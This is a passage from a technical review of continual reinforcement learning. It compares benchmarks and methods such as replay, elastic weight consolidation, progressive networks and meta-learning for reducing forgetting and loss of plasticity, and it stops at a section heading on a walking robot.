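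The basic agent's forward transfer fell from 0.32 in the first pass through the ten tasks to 0.08 in the second, even though it had already trained on every task. This may reflect loss of plasticity, but the design of the experiment also contributed. When a task returned, the agent started it with a new output layer, an empty buffer and random actions. When Wołczyk and colleagues kept the buffer, or let the agent explore with its current policy, training on a task helped more with the same task later.

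Forgetting can slow later learning even if old tasks never return. Wołczyk and colleagues found tasks A and C such that learning A first made C faster to learn. When they inserted an unhelpful task B between them, much of this benefit could disappear, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Retaining skills can therefore help with new tasks, a benefit that a regret bound for unrelated contexts does not capture.

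Results from different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that some of the original reward functions had faults, which a later version of the tasks corrected.

### The order of tasks

When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order and started with parallel parking, PPO and Drama again forgot quickly, and SAC again remembered for as long as its buffer held enough old data. But all the agents did worse at diagonal and perpendicular parking than in the original order. Nolle and colleagues suggest that trying to learn parallel parking first left a bias that hindered later learning.

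Parallel parking was an unusual starting task, however, because none of the agents could learn it properly even on its own. PPO levelled off at a success rate of about 60%, even with twice as much training. The main cause was the reward function, which measured the difference between the car's heading and the bay's. A car facing the opposite way had to turn 180 degrees to earn the full reward, although parking in either direction was acceptable. Once the reward treated both directions equally, PPO drove up to the bay but stopped beside it, and it learned to park only after further tuning. The reversed sequence therefore began with 500,000 steps of training on a badly specified task. It shows that a bad start can do lasting harm, but it is weaker evidence of how order matters among tasks that an agent can learn.

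The starting task also appears to matter outside reinforcement learning. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) tested all 24 orders of four tasks in which a model predicts the movement of road users. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on the current task. The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of that effect, and the model did worst when it started with the smallest data set.

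This is partly due to how the study measured backward transfer. After each of the second, third and fourth tasks, it averaged the changes in scores on the earlier tasks, then averaged the three results. The first task makes up all of the first average, half of the second and one-third of the last, so its initial score has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or 61%. If the model learns that task badly at first, it has more room to improve later, and its backward transfer looks better. Ranking algorithms by backward transfer could therefore give a different order from ranking them by final error. Most reinforcement learning experiments use only one or two task orders, so they could have the same problem.

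Two tasks can affect each other in opposite ways. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) trained agents on pairs of robot-arm tasks and compared them with specialists in each task. Some tasks helped their partner but were harmed by it. Then it can be better to train on the harmed task alone first and on both together afterward, provided the first task is still available.

### The similarity of tasks

The agents forgot even though the parking tasks look alike. An extension of the two-weight taxi example shows that whether similarity protects old skills depends on what the tasks have in common. In this extension, each context is a vector of length 1, and the overlap c between two contexts ranges from 0 if they share nothing to 1 if they are identical. The agent first learns that context A gives a reward of 1, and then trains fully on context B.

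- If B pays 0, the prediction for A falls by c². The more alike the contexts are, the more the agent forgets.
- If B also pays 1, the prediction for A is off by c(1 − c). This error is zero for unrelated and for identical contexts, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 halfway between.

The only experiment on this question that used a simple reinforcement learner found no clear pattern. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in August 2026, Graham (2023) used tabular Q-learning, which avoids the complications of a neural network. The agent had to cross a map of connected points from the far left to the far right in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 episodes on an original map and another 2,500 on an altered one, and was then tested on the original. Because the two maps shared most of their points, training on the second overwrote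 table entries that the agent needed for the first. Graham ran 100 trials for each of three map sizes, with ten degrees of alteration.

Some agents took thousands of extra steps on the original map after the second round of training. On the two simpler types of map, average forgetting was highest when the altered map was very similar to the original or very different from it. On the most complex type, average forgetting was roughly the same across levels of similarity. Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own, and suggests that the effect depends on task complexity.

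This is weak evidence that similarity has no effect, because the measurements were very noisy. Few pairs of maps were very similar or very different, and similarity was measured from areas and positions, although only the connections between points mattered to the agent. Forgetting was the absolute difference in steps, so an agent that improved on the original map also counted as having forgotten. The test also involved a lot of chance, because its rule for choosing actions made an agent with an accurate table only about 1.3 times as likely to take a 20-step route as a 22-step one.

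Work on supervised learning gives clearer results, but they conflict. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network forgot more of its first task when the final task shared fewer classes with it. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) found a case where forgetting increased when the first two of four tasks shared more classes. Graham cites other work on deep networks in which forgetting was worst when tasks were moderately similar, as in the taxi example with equal rewards.

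Advice on how to order tasks also conflicts. *Formalizing Forgetting* favours placing similar tasks close together, whereas the 2023 theory favours alternating between different kinds of task, at least in some cases. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In its linear model, the effect of similarity on the error depends on whether the two tasks are neighbours or far apart in the sequence. According to *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), shuffling the tasks reduces forgetting, while choosing each next task by a similarity rule can increase it if no task may be repeated. Allowing repeats reduces that harm.

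These results may help someone designing a training programme, but they are less useful to an agent in a changing environment, which usually cannot choose what comes next.

### What task sequences leave out

Task sequences make forgetting easy to measure because the experimenter controls when each task starts and can return to it for a test. This control also removes much of the difficulty of repeated shift. In Continual World, the agent knows when the task changes and which output layer to use, and some methods also need to know how many tasks there will be. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the benchmark cannot test gradual change. Every episode also starts from a new arrangement of objects, so a mistake has no consequences after the episode ends.

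The sequences are also short. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, the longest sequence has 20 tasks in the Continual World benchmark, 16 in COOM and 15 in CORA. Newer benchmarks have kept the same basic design. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) offers more realistic simulated robots and many more variations, but the agents still learn a sequence of tasks.

Experimenters often tune an agent's settings, such as its learning rate, on the same run that they report. Wołczyk and colleagues chose theirs to maximise average performance at the end of the sequence. Someone who deploys an agent for years cannot tune it this way, because they would have to run the whole deployment in advance. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) therefore allowed tuning on only the first part of a run and then fixed the settings for the rest.

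In one test, a DQN agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects while two entries in its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. Its settings were tuned on the first 100,000 of ten million steps, a period that included about ten swaps. The chosen settings worked well at first, but performance then collapsed. In another test, Mesbahi and colleagues tuned SAC on the first 1% of a run in which a four-legged robot had to walk for the first half and run for the second. The robot learned walking faster than it did with the usual settings but learned almost nothing about running.

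Short tuning tends to favour settings that learn quickly. In the paddle test it selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole run selected 0.0001. DQN also did badly at balancing a pole on a cart, where the environment never changed, so distributional shift alone does not explain the failures. Settings that look best early in a run can be poor choices for a long one. Nolle and colleagues had a similar problem when settings that suited perpendicular parking failed on parallel parking.

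### The case for one uninterrupted lifetime

Meinert and colleagues argue that tests of continual reinforcement learning should meet three conditions at once: the agent receives no task labels or announcements of a change, nobody resets the environment, and the agent keeps learning throughout. The agent may still receive an instruction that states a goal, as long as the instruction does not reveal which task it is in.

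Meinert and colleagues object to task sequences mainly because the experimenter does part of the agent's work. The agent can use a task label to choose its behaviour and a boundary to decide when to store what it has learned. A reset can refill a resource the agent has used up, or free the agent from a position it could not have escaped. Resets also let the agent practise repeatedly from the same starting point. Meinert and colleagues do not object to dividing the record of a run into episodes, as long as the divisions neither inform the agent nor change its situation.

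They also argue that separate tests cannot show whether one agent has several abilities at once. An agent may remember well in one experiment and explore well in another, yet forget when it has to do both. None of the benchmarks they review tests all the abilities on their list in one uninterrupted run. They still consider task sequences useful for controlled comparisons.

Some experiments already meet the three conditions. In one, Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup placed an agent in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of items to collect, where the rewards for some items reversed from time to time without warning. Earlier rewards returned, as old conditions do for the taxi. But they measured the rate of reward, which depends on both what the agent remembered and how fast it relearned. The two are harder to separate in an uninterrupted run, because nobody stops to test the agent on an old context.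 In a simulator, an experimenter could test a frozen copy of the agent while the original continued, but this is much harder with a physical robot.

Meinert and colleagues propose a game in which the agent moves across a grid and eats beans to maintain its food and water levels. The beans come in four flavours, whose colours vary by region. A salty bean raises the agent's food level at once but lowers its water level ten steps later, so the agent should have a source of water ready. Eaten beans do not grow back, which forces the agent to move on. Colours from earlier regions sometimes reappear, so the experimenter can test, without stopping the game, whether the agent has retained what it learned about them.

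No agent has yet been evaluated on the game. Meinert and colleagues expect that a large pretrained language model might play well without learning anything new, so they ask for reports of pretraining and computing costs alongside the scores. The game also does not include the hardest form of repeated shift. A colour always stands for the same flavour, and a flavour always has the same effect, so new experience adds to the old without contradicting it. An agent could therefore succeed at the game without being able to handle a station where waiting is rewarded in the morning but not at midday.

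## Experiments on methods for reducing forgetting

The two-weight taxi agent lost half of what it had learned about the morning because the midday error had no term for how much worse the morning prediction became. An agent can reduce this forgetting by continuing to train on stored morning data, by resisting changes to the weights that its morning prediction depends on, or by using new weights for midday. Pan and colleagues classify methods by the kind of knowledge they store or transfer, which may be policies, experience, a model of the environment's dynamics, or rewards.

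### Replaying old experience

SAC's buffer in the parking experiment discarded the oldest data first, so it stopped protecting the earliest skills. Reservoir sampling avoids this problem by giving every past item, old or recent, the same chance of being in the buffer. It would have left the same buffer of one million items with about 250,000 from each of the four tasks at the end of the run.

Replay is harder to combine with an on-policy algorithm such as PPO, which improves its policy using actions that the current policy chose. Nolle and colleagues point out that stored actions come from outdated policies, so they may not indicate how to improve the current one. Suppose the taxi's old policy waited at the station 90% of the time and headed downtown 10% of the time, while the current policy waits 30% of the time and heads downtown 70% of the time. The stored data then contains too many waits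 and too few trips downtown. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each stored example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is 1/3 for a wait and 7 for a trip downtown. This makes the average correct, but the few trips downtown then have so much weight that one unusual trip can dominate an update.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, proposed a method called CLEAR that limits this problem.

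1. The agent acts with its current policy and adds the new experience to a buffer by reservoir sampling. With each action it also stores the probabilities that its policy gave to the possible actions, and its estimate of the state's value.
2. It trains on a mixture of new and stored experience, normally half of each.
3. It applies the importance ratios but caps them, so that no single example counts for too much. The cap makes updates less noisy at the price of some bias.
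4. For stored experience only, it adds two penalties for departing from its past outputs. One is the KL divergence between the old policy μ and the current policy π, Σ μ(a | s) log[μ(a | s) / π(a | s)], summed over the actions. The other is the squared difference between the old and current value estimates.

The penalties in the fourth step, known as behavioural cloning, directly preserve old behaviour. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that these penalties also make the corrections in the third step more reliable, because the ratios stay closer to 1 when the new policy stays close to the old one.

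The main test used three tasks in a simulated 3D world: finding objects, collecting the good ones, and opening doors with keys. The agent cycled through the tasks repeatedly in a fixed order. The table gives the average reward on each task over the whole run, including periods when the agent was training on another task. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting good objects | Keys and doors |
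|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One after another, without replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| One after another, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with stored experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

Without replay, the agent earned little more than half the reward it earned when trained on all three tasks at once. CLEAR recovered most of the difference but still fell 12% short on the keys task. Most of the benefit came from replay, and cloning added a smaller amount.

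An agent that learned only from its buffer did much worse on the keys task. To investigate this, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. The standard version of CLEAR learned it equally well early or late because it also trains on new experience. The buffer-only version learned it less well the later it was introduced, because the new task then made up a smaller share of the buffer.

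Replay needs memory to store old data. In a run of 900 million frames, buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well, and one of 5 million led to only slightly more forgetting. Five million frames of video is still a lot for a small robot to store. Some researchers have replaced the buffer with a generative model that imitates old data, but according to Nolle and colleagues this seems to work only for small numbers of tasks, because the model's capacity runs out.

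Replay can also preserve behavior that is no longer useful. Rolnick and colleagues note that if the set of available actions changes, imitating the old policy could do harm, and that such cases may require algorithms that forget selectively. The same would apply if the taxi's station closed permanently.

### Protecting important weights

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that needs no old data while learning a new task. EWC summarizes what the agent must remember about an old task as a penalty on changes to its weights.

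The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and let D_A and D_B be independent sets of data from tasks A and B. Then

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B).

The left-hand side measures how probable the weights are given both tasks, and the goal is to maximise it. The first term on the right is the negative of the training loss on task B, and the last term does not depend on the weights. The middle term, p(θ | D_A), therefore contains all the relevant information about task A.

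For a large network this distribution is too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_A, the value the weight had at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a downward parabola, so maximising the probability becomes minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²,

where L_B is the loss on task B and the sum runs over all the weights. F_i is the importance of weight i to task A. The agent estimates it with the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log probability of the network's outputs with respect to that weight. Near the best weights for task A, this approximates the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away. The strength λ would be 1 if the approximation were exact, but in practice experimenters tune it.

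With a penalty strength of 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by one unit adds a penalty of ½ × 10 × 1² = 5, while the same move for a weight of importance 0.1 adds only 0.05. Training on task B can therefore change the second weight almost freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that these differences in importance matter on an image-recognition problem. When they penalized every weight equally, the network remembered the first task much better but could not learn the second properly.

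The approximation loses information because it treats each weight separately. In the taxi example, both weights are 0.5 at the end of the morning, and they are equally important because both count in the morning. The correct solution lowers the station weight to 0 and raises the morning weight to 1, which leaves the morning prediction unchanged, but EWC penalises both changes. The morning weight does not affect the midday prediction, so it stays at 0.5. If the midday loss is half the squared error, and λ and both importances are 1, the station weight settles at 0.25. The agent then predicts 0.25 at midday instead of 0, and 0.75 in the morning instead of 1. The two errors add up to 0.5 whatever the strength of the penalty, so a stronger penalty only shifts error from the morning to midday. With a penalty that also recorded how the weights interact, the agent would have found the correct solution,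 but this would require a number for every pair of weights, which is impractical in a large network.

The original reinforcement learning test of EWC used sets of ten Atari games, which came in random order and returned several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. An agent without EWC never reached a total of 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. A separate short-term replay buffer for each game and some game-specific parameters also helped the agents with EWC. These agents inferred which game they were playing, and giving them the true label improved their total only modestly.

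EWC had a much less favourable result in a newer test. Nolle and colleagues added it to the PPO agent in their 2026 parking experiment and tried five combinations of penalty strength and γ, which controls how quickly the penalties for older tasks fade. The best combination, a strength of 1 with γ = 0.5, raised backward transfer only from −0.904 to −0.764, so the agent still lost most of its earlier parking skills. With γ at 0.9, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 10 did not reduce forgetting and cut forward transfer from 0.067 to 0.031. Nolle and colleagues add that other researchers have also struggled to find a strength that prevents forgetting without blocking new learning. The test does not rule out a better setting, because it tried only five combinations and the right strength varies greatly between networks, but an agent in a changing environment cannot go back and repeat its training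 to search for one.

### One set of weights that fades

Original EWC keeps a copy of the weights and their importances for every task, so its memory grows with the number of tasks. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, described a version that needs constant memory. Online EWC keeps only the latest weights and one running total of importance, which it updates after each task by the rule

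new total = γ × old total + importance for the latest task.

If γ is below 1, older tasks gradually lose their protection. With γ = 0.95, a task's contribution falls to about 60% after ten more tasks and 8% after fifty. Schwarz and colleagues call this graceful forgetting, and argue that a network of fixed size needs it to make room for new tasks.

The difference grows with the number of tasks. For example, a weight might have an importance of only 0.1 to every task, with all the penalties pulling it towards the same value. The table shows the total penalty for moving this weight by one unit, again with a strength of 1.

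| Earlier tasks | EWC | Online EWC, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 99 | 4.95 | 0.99 |

After 99 tasks, original EWC penalizes changing this unimportant weight about as much as it would penalize changing a weight of importance 10 after a single task. Online EWC's penalty for the same change never exceeds 1.

### Separate and growing networks

The surest way to keep an old skill is to leave its weights alone. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a network of its own, called a column. When a task ends, the agent freezes its column permanently and adds a new one with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from its own previous layer and from the previous layers of all the older columns:

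h_i^{(k)} = f(W_i^{(k)} h_{i−1}^{(k)} + Σ U_i^{(k:j)} h_{i−1}^{(j)}), summed over the older columns j < k.

Here h_i^{(k)} is the output of layer i in column k, W and U are matrices of trainable weights, and f is a non-linear function. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so later learning cannot affect an earlier policy. This design rules out forgetting, but it also prevents old skills from improving.

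Rusu and colleagues therefore tested whether the connections between a progressive network's columns helped it learn new tasks. They measured the average score during training as a percentage of the score of a single network that learned the same task from scratch. On randomly chosen Atari games, a two-column network had a median of 112%, and an ordinary network that had first trained on another game had 110%. On altered versions of the game Pong, the medians were 169% and 160%. A control in which the first column was frozen with random weights reached 131% on Pong, so some of the gain there did not come from earlier learning. All the figures are averages of the best three of 25 runs with different settings, which makes them optimistic. Progressive networks thus transferred skills about as well as ordinary retraining, but without losing the old ones.

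This method scales poorly with the number of tasks because each new column connects to all earlier ones. With 10 tasks there are 45 sets of connections between columns, and with 100 tasks there are 4,950. The agent must also know which task it faces in order to select a column. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (November 2026), a successor, makes each set of connections smaller. For layers of width d, it replaces the full matrix of d² entries with the product of two thin matrices that have 2rd entries in total, where r is the rank. With d = 256 and r = 8, that is 4,096 entries instead of 65,536. The number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks. The successor also adds a gate that can close each connection, because irrelevant features from old columns can make a new task harder to learn than it would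 be in isolation.

Progress & Compress (Schwarz et al.) uses only two networks, regardless of the number of tasks, and alternates between two phases.

- In the progress phase, a network called the active column learns the current task without restrictions. It can draw on a second network, the knowledge base, through connections like those in a progressive network. The knowledge base does not change.
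- In the compress phase, the agent trains the knowledge base to imitate the active column, by minimising the KL divergence between their policies. Online EWC protects what the knowledge base already holds. The active column can then be reset for the next task.

Schwarz and colleagues measured forgetting on a supervised problem in which a network learned to recognise the characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time. The table shows the average accuracy over all 50 alphabets after one pass through the sequence and after five.

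| Method | Stored parameters | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each alphabet | 5.7 million | 88.3% | – |
| Progressive networks | 108 million | 86.5% | – |
| Progress & Compress | 0.66 million | 70.3% | 82.8% |
| Online EWC | 0.45 million | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| Original EWC | 11.1 million | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.22 million | 26.2% | 60.7% |

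Progressive networks needed 19 times as much memory as 50 unconnected networks and were slightly less accurate, since learning one alphabet helped little with learning another. Progress & Compress used less than 1% as much memory as progressive networks but lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on the first pass through the alphabets. It recovered most of this loss as the alphabets returned. On six Atari games that returned five times, it did clearly better than online EWC on several games and about as well or slightly worse on the others.

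### Holding the policy steady on past contexts

The methods that protect weights need to know when a task ends, but an agent in a gradually changing environment cannot always tell. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) presents Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), which works without task labels. It addresses changes driven by factors that the agent's actions do not influence.

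At each update, the agent picks out stored experiences whose context lies outside the range of its recent ones. It then improves its policy on the recent experience while limiting how far the policy may move on the old ones. In simplified form, it solves

minimise L(θ; recent data), subject to average D_KL(π_old, π_θ) ≤ c on the selected old data,

where L is the ordinary loss of the learning algorithm, π_old is the policy just before the update, D_KL is the KL divergence and c is a small constant.

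In the taxi example with two weights, the same idea finds the solution that EWC missed. Midday training lowers the station weight, but the morning prediction, which is the sum of the two weights, has to stay near 1. The morning weight therefore rises as the station weight falls, until the station weight is 0 and the morning weight is 1. The constraint applies to the network's outputs, so the weights can change as long as their effects cancel out.

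Like CLEAR, LCPO needs a store of past experience, but it uses the old data only to limit the update and never learns from the old rewards. It therefore does not matter that an outdated policy chose the old actions, a problem that makes replay awkward for PPO. *Locally Constrained Policy Optimization for Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Input-Driven Environments* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes LCPO as an on-policy method.

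Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on simulated robots, classic control problems and computer systems, using both artificial and recorded context data. It outperformed various other methods and did about as well as a "prescient" agent trained offline on all the contexts together. This is a demanding comparison because training on all the contexts at once removes the problem of forgetting.

The result depends on the agent being able to measure the context, or at least something that reveals it, to identify which old experiences differ from the current ones. The method also compares each update only with the policy just before it, so many small permitted changes could in principle add up to a large one. CLEAR guards against such drift by storing the policy's original outputs.

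### Learning to adapt quickly

Forgetting would matter less if an agent could readjust within a few steps each time the context changed. Meta-learning aims to make this possible by training an agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. VariBAD, a well-known example that Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, represents the differences between tasks with a short list of numbers, m, that the agent cannot observe.

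1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a belief about m, in the form of a mean and a spread.
2. A decoder learns to predict the transitions and rewards of the task from m. This forces the encoder to put useful information into its belief. A KL divergence term keeps the belief from moving further than the evidence justifies.
3. The policy receives the belief along with the state. It can therefore explore while the belief is vague and exploit what it knows once the belief is precise.

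After this training, the agent adapts to a task by updating its belief, without changing its weights. It needs little memory and cannot overwrite what it learned in training. However, developers must first have a large and varied collection of tasks to train it on.

One limitation of training on a fixed distribution of tasks is that each task stays the same from beginning to end, so the agent learns to treat all its evidence as being about a single m. In the earlier example, the driver's station brings a fare on nine waits in ten in good periods and one in ten in bad ones. Each success multiplies the odds of a good period by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. If the driver assumes that the period never changes, then after 20 successes it takes 20 failures in a row to bring the odds back to even. A driver who expects a change on 2% of waits would think a bad period more likely after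 only two failures. In later tests, the VariBAD agent did fail to adapt when the hidden context changed while it was acting. A model of how contexts follow one another, like the one in LILAC, removes this limitation if the changes are predictable.

The other limitation is that the belief can only identify contexts that the encoder and decoder have learned to represent. If roadworks close the station forecourt and nothing like that occurred in training, the agent may mistake the new context for the most similar familiar one and act on it with confidence. Its developers could resume training on the new conditions, but this would change the weights again and bring back the risk of forgetting. Meta-learning therefore prepares the agent for changes within its distribution of tasks, but not for changes to the distribution itself.

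### One hundred kitchens

Most of the comparisons so far involved few tasks or were made before 2020. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that runs fast enough for much longer sequences, with 100 tasks taking a few hours on a single graphics processor. Two agents share a kitchen on a grid, where they have to put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. A program generates a new kitchen for each task. On the hardest of three levels, walls may divide the kitchen so that neither agent can make soup alone. A score of 1 means that the pair delivered as much soup as one perfect agent could, so a pair that works well together can score above 1.

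The agents trained on each task for 100 million steps with a multi-agent form of PPO. The table gives their average score over all tasks at the end of the main comparison and their forgetting, which is roughly the fraction of a task's score that they lost during later training. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Method | Score, level 1 | Forgetting, level 1 | Score, level 3 | Forgetting, level 3 |
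|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Online MAS | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| MAS | 1.28 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| ER-ACE | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

PackNet, the most successful method in Continual World, also came first at every level here. MAS resembles EWC but measures a weight's importance by how much it affects the policy's output. AGEM and ER-ACE store old experience. AGEM adjusts each update so that it does not conflict with the stored examples, and ER-ACE replays them with a loss that treats old and new data differently.

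The most important result came from lengthening the task sequence. With 10 tasks on level 1, original EWC scored 1.60 and online EWC 1.55, a difference within the margin of error. With 100 tasks, original EWC fell to 0.23 while online EWC scored 1.45. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulated penalties, which left the shared part of the network with too little freedom to learn. The earlier example showed the same effect, with the penalty for moving an unimportant weight rising from 0.45 to 4.95. With only 10 tasks, about the length most researchers use, the two methods would have looked equally good. The comparison covers only the two versions of EWC, so it doesn't show how well PackNet would perform if it had to divide one network among 100 tasks.

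Letting old penalties fade does not always help, however. Tomilin and colleagues write that the online versions clearly outperformed the originals, but for MAS this holds only on level 1. On level 3, online MAS scored 0.53, compared with 0.81 for the original, and forgot far more. The rate at which penalties fade has to suit the tasks, and on level 3 it was apparently too fast for MAS.

EWC prevented nearly all forgetting in MEAL but hardly helped in the parking experiment. This may be partly because MEAL gave the agents a separate output layer for each task and told them which one to use. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate layers, the scores of EWC, MAS and ER-ACE dropped to about a third. Nolle and colleagues do not mention giving their parking agents any such help. The low forgetting in MEAL is therefore evidence that a penalty can protect a network's shared layers, but not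 that it can do so for an agent that has to recognise the context itself.

Studies also differ on whether replay or weight protection works better. In 2018, Rolnick and colleagues tested the replay method CLEAR on the six Atari games that Schwarz and colleagues had used. CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than EWC, without any signal of when the game changed. In MEAL, both methods that store old experience did worse than online EWC. But MEAL did not include CLEAR, and its agents learned with an on-policy algorithm, which is poorly suited to replay. These results do not show that either approach is better in general.

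MEAL also tested changes that come from teammates. In medium-sized kitchens, forgetting under online EWC rose from 0.06 with two agents to 0.82 with four, because each agent's teammates are also learning. In another test, one agent cooked with eight partners in turn, each with a different fixed strategy. Without a method for reducing forgetting, the agent forgot how to work with each partner soon after that partner left. With online EWC or online MAS, it retained much more.

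### Task boundaries and slower learning

The methods differ in what they must know about the changes.

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | A sample of past experience, with its outputs at the time | Nothing about tasks |
| LCPO | A sample of past experience | A measurement of the context, but no labels or boundaries |
| VariBAD | Its trained network and a current belief | Nothing during use, but training requires a suitable collection of tasks |
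| Online EWC | The latest weights and one total of importances | When a task ends |
| Progress & Compress | Two networks and one total of importances | When a task ends |
| Original EWC | Weights and importances for every task | When a task ends |
| Progressive networks, PackNet | Frozen weights for every task | When a task ends, and which task is in force whenever the agent acts |

Schwarz and colleagues argue that knowing when a task ends is a much weaker requirement than knowing which task is in force, since a change in the pattern of rewards is often enough to reveal a boundary. An agent could therefore use a change detector to find task boundaries. But if the detector were late, the weights would already have begun to change, and EWC would anchor them at the wrong values unless the agent had saved an earlier copy. Each false alarm would add an unnecessary column to a progressive network.

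The agent must be able to tell contexts apart even when the method needs no task boundaries. If the taxi driver has no clock and the policy has no memory of recent fares, replaying morning and midday data only produces a compromise between the behaviors suited to each period.

Protecting against forgetting can also slow new learning. Schwarz and colleagues measured this by training agents on one to five Atari games and then on a new one. The figures are scores on the new game as a percentage of the score of an agent trained only on that game.

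| Method | After one earlier game | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress & Compress, active column | 127% | 125% | 128% |
| Ordinary training | 117% | 117% | 98% |
| Original EWC | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Online EWC | 53% | 49% | 57% |

With EWC, training on a single earlier game cut the score on the new one by almost half. Online EWC did benefit from earlier training on a set of similar mazes, so the harm depends on how much the tasks have in common. Progress & Compress avoided this harm because its active column learns without any penalty. However, its scores come from that column before the compress phase, and the knowledge base may not retain all of the new skill.

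Forward transfer in MEAL also appears to show that too much protection can prevent learning, with EWC at −0.58 on level 1 against −0.05 for PackNet and 0.04 for AGEM. These numbers are hard to interpret because the formula based on learning speed divides by 1 minus the average score of an agent that learns from scratch, and scores in MEAL can exceed 1. If that agent averages 1.2 and the continual learner averages 1.4, the formula gives −1, although the continual learner did better. The fall of EWC to 0.23 over 100 tasks is sounder evidence.

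When tasks return, an agent may perform better with less than the maximum protection against forgetting. Schwarz and colleagues found that lowering γ, which weakens the penalties that protect earlier learning, could raise an agent's overall performance on the repeated Atari games. The agent forgot more of each game between visits, but it was freer to learn and typically reached a higher score on the next visit.

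## Long-run experiments on loss of plasticity

An agent can fail after many changes even if it never needs its old skills again. If the taxi's city changes every month and earlier conditions never return, forgetting does no harm. But after hundreds of changes, loss of plasticity may cause the network to learn each new month's conditions more slowly and less accurately than it learned the first month's.

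### Tests on new tasks

Experimenters measure forgetting on old tasks and plasticity on new ones. To test plasticity, they compare the agent with a freshly initialised network that gets the same training on the new task. If the agent scores only 0.60 on task 50, where a fresh network scores 0.90, it has lost plasticity, even if it still does well on every earlier task.

The fresh network shows how hard the new task is. When all tasks are about equally hard, a steady fall in the scores on new tasks is enough evidence of loss of plasticity without this comparison. The forward transfer formula based on learning speed makes a similar comparison, but in a short sequence a negative value may only mean that the previous task was misleading. The short sequences common in tests of forgetting may also miss a decline that builds up over hundreds of tasks.

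### Thousands of image tasks

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the problem with much longer sequences of tasks. In the main test, a network learned to tell two classes of image apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The data set has 1,000 classes, which allow about half a million pairs. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones.

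The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate shown, it did either worse than a linear network, which has no hidden units, or only slightly better. These results are averages over 30 runs.

Earlier training can help for a while before it starts to hurt. In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained a larger network on 100 image classes, adding five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it beat networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

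They also trained networks on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled in a new order. Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even one with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Changing the task less often did not prevent the decline. Plasticity also declined when the changes were gradual. On a small prediction problem where one input at a time occasionally flipped, the error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tested.

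### A walking robot on changing floors

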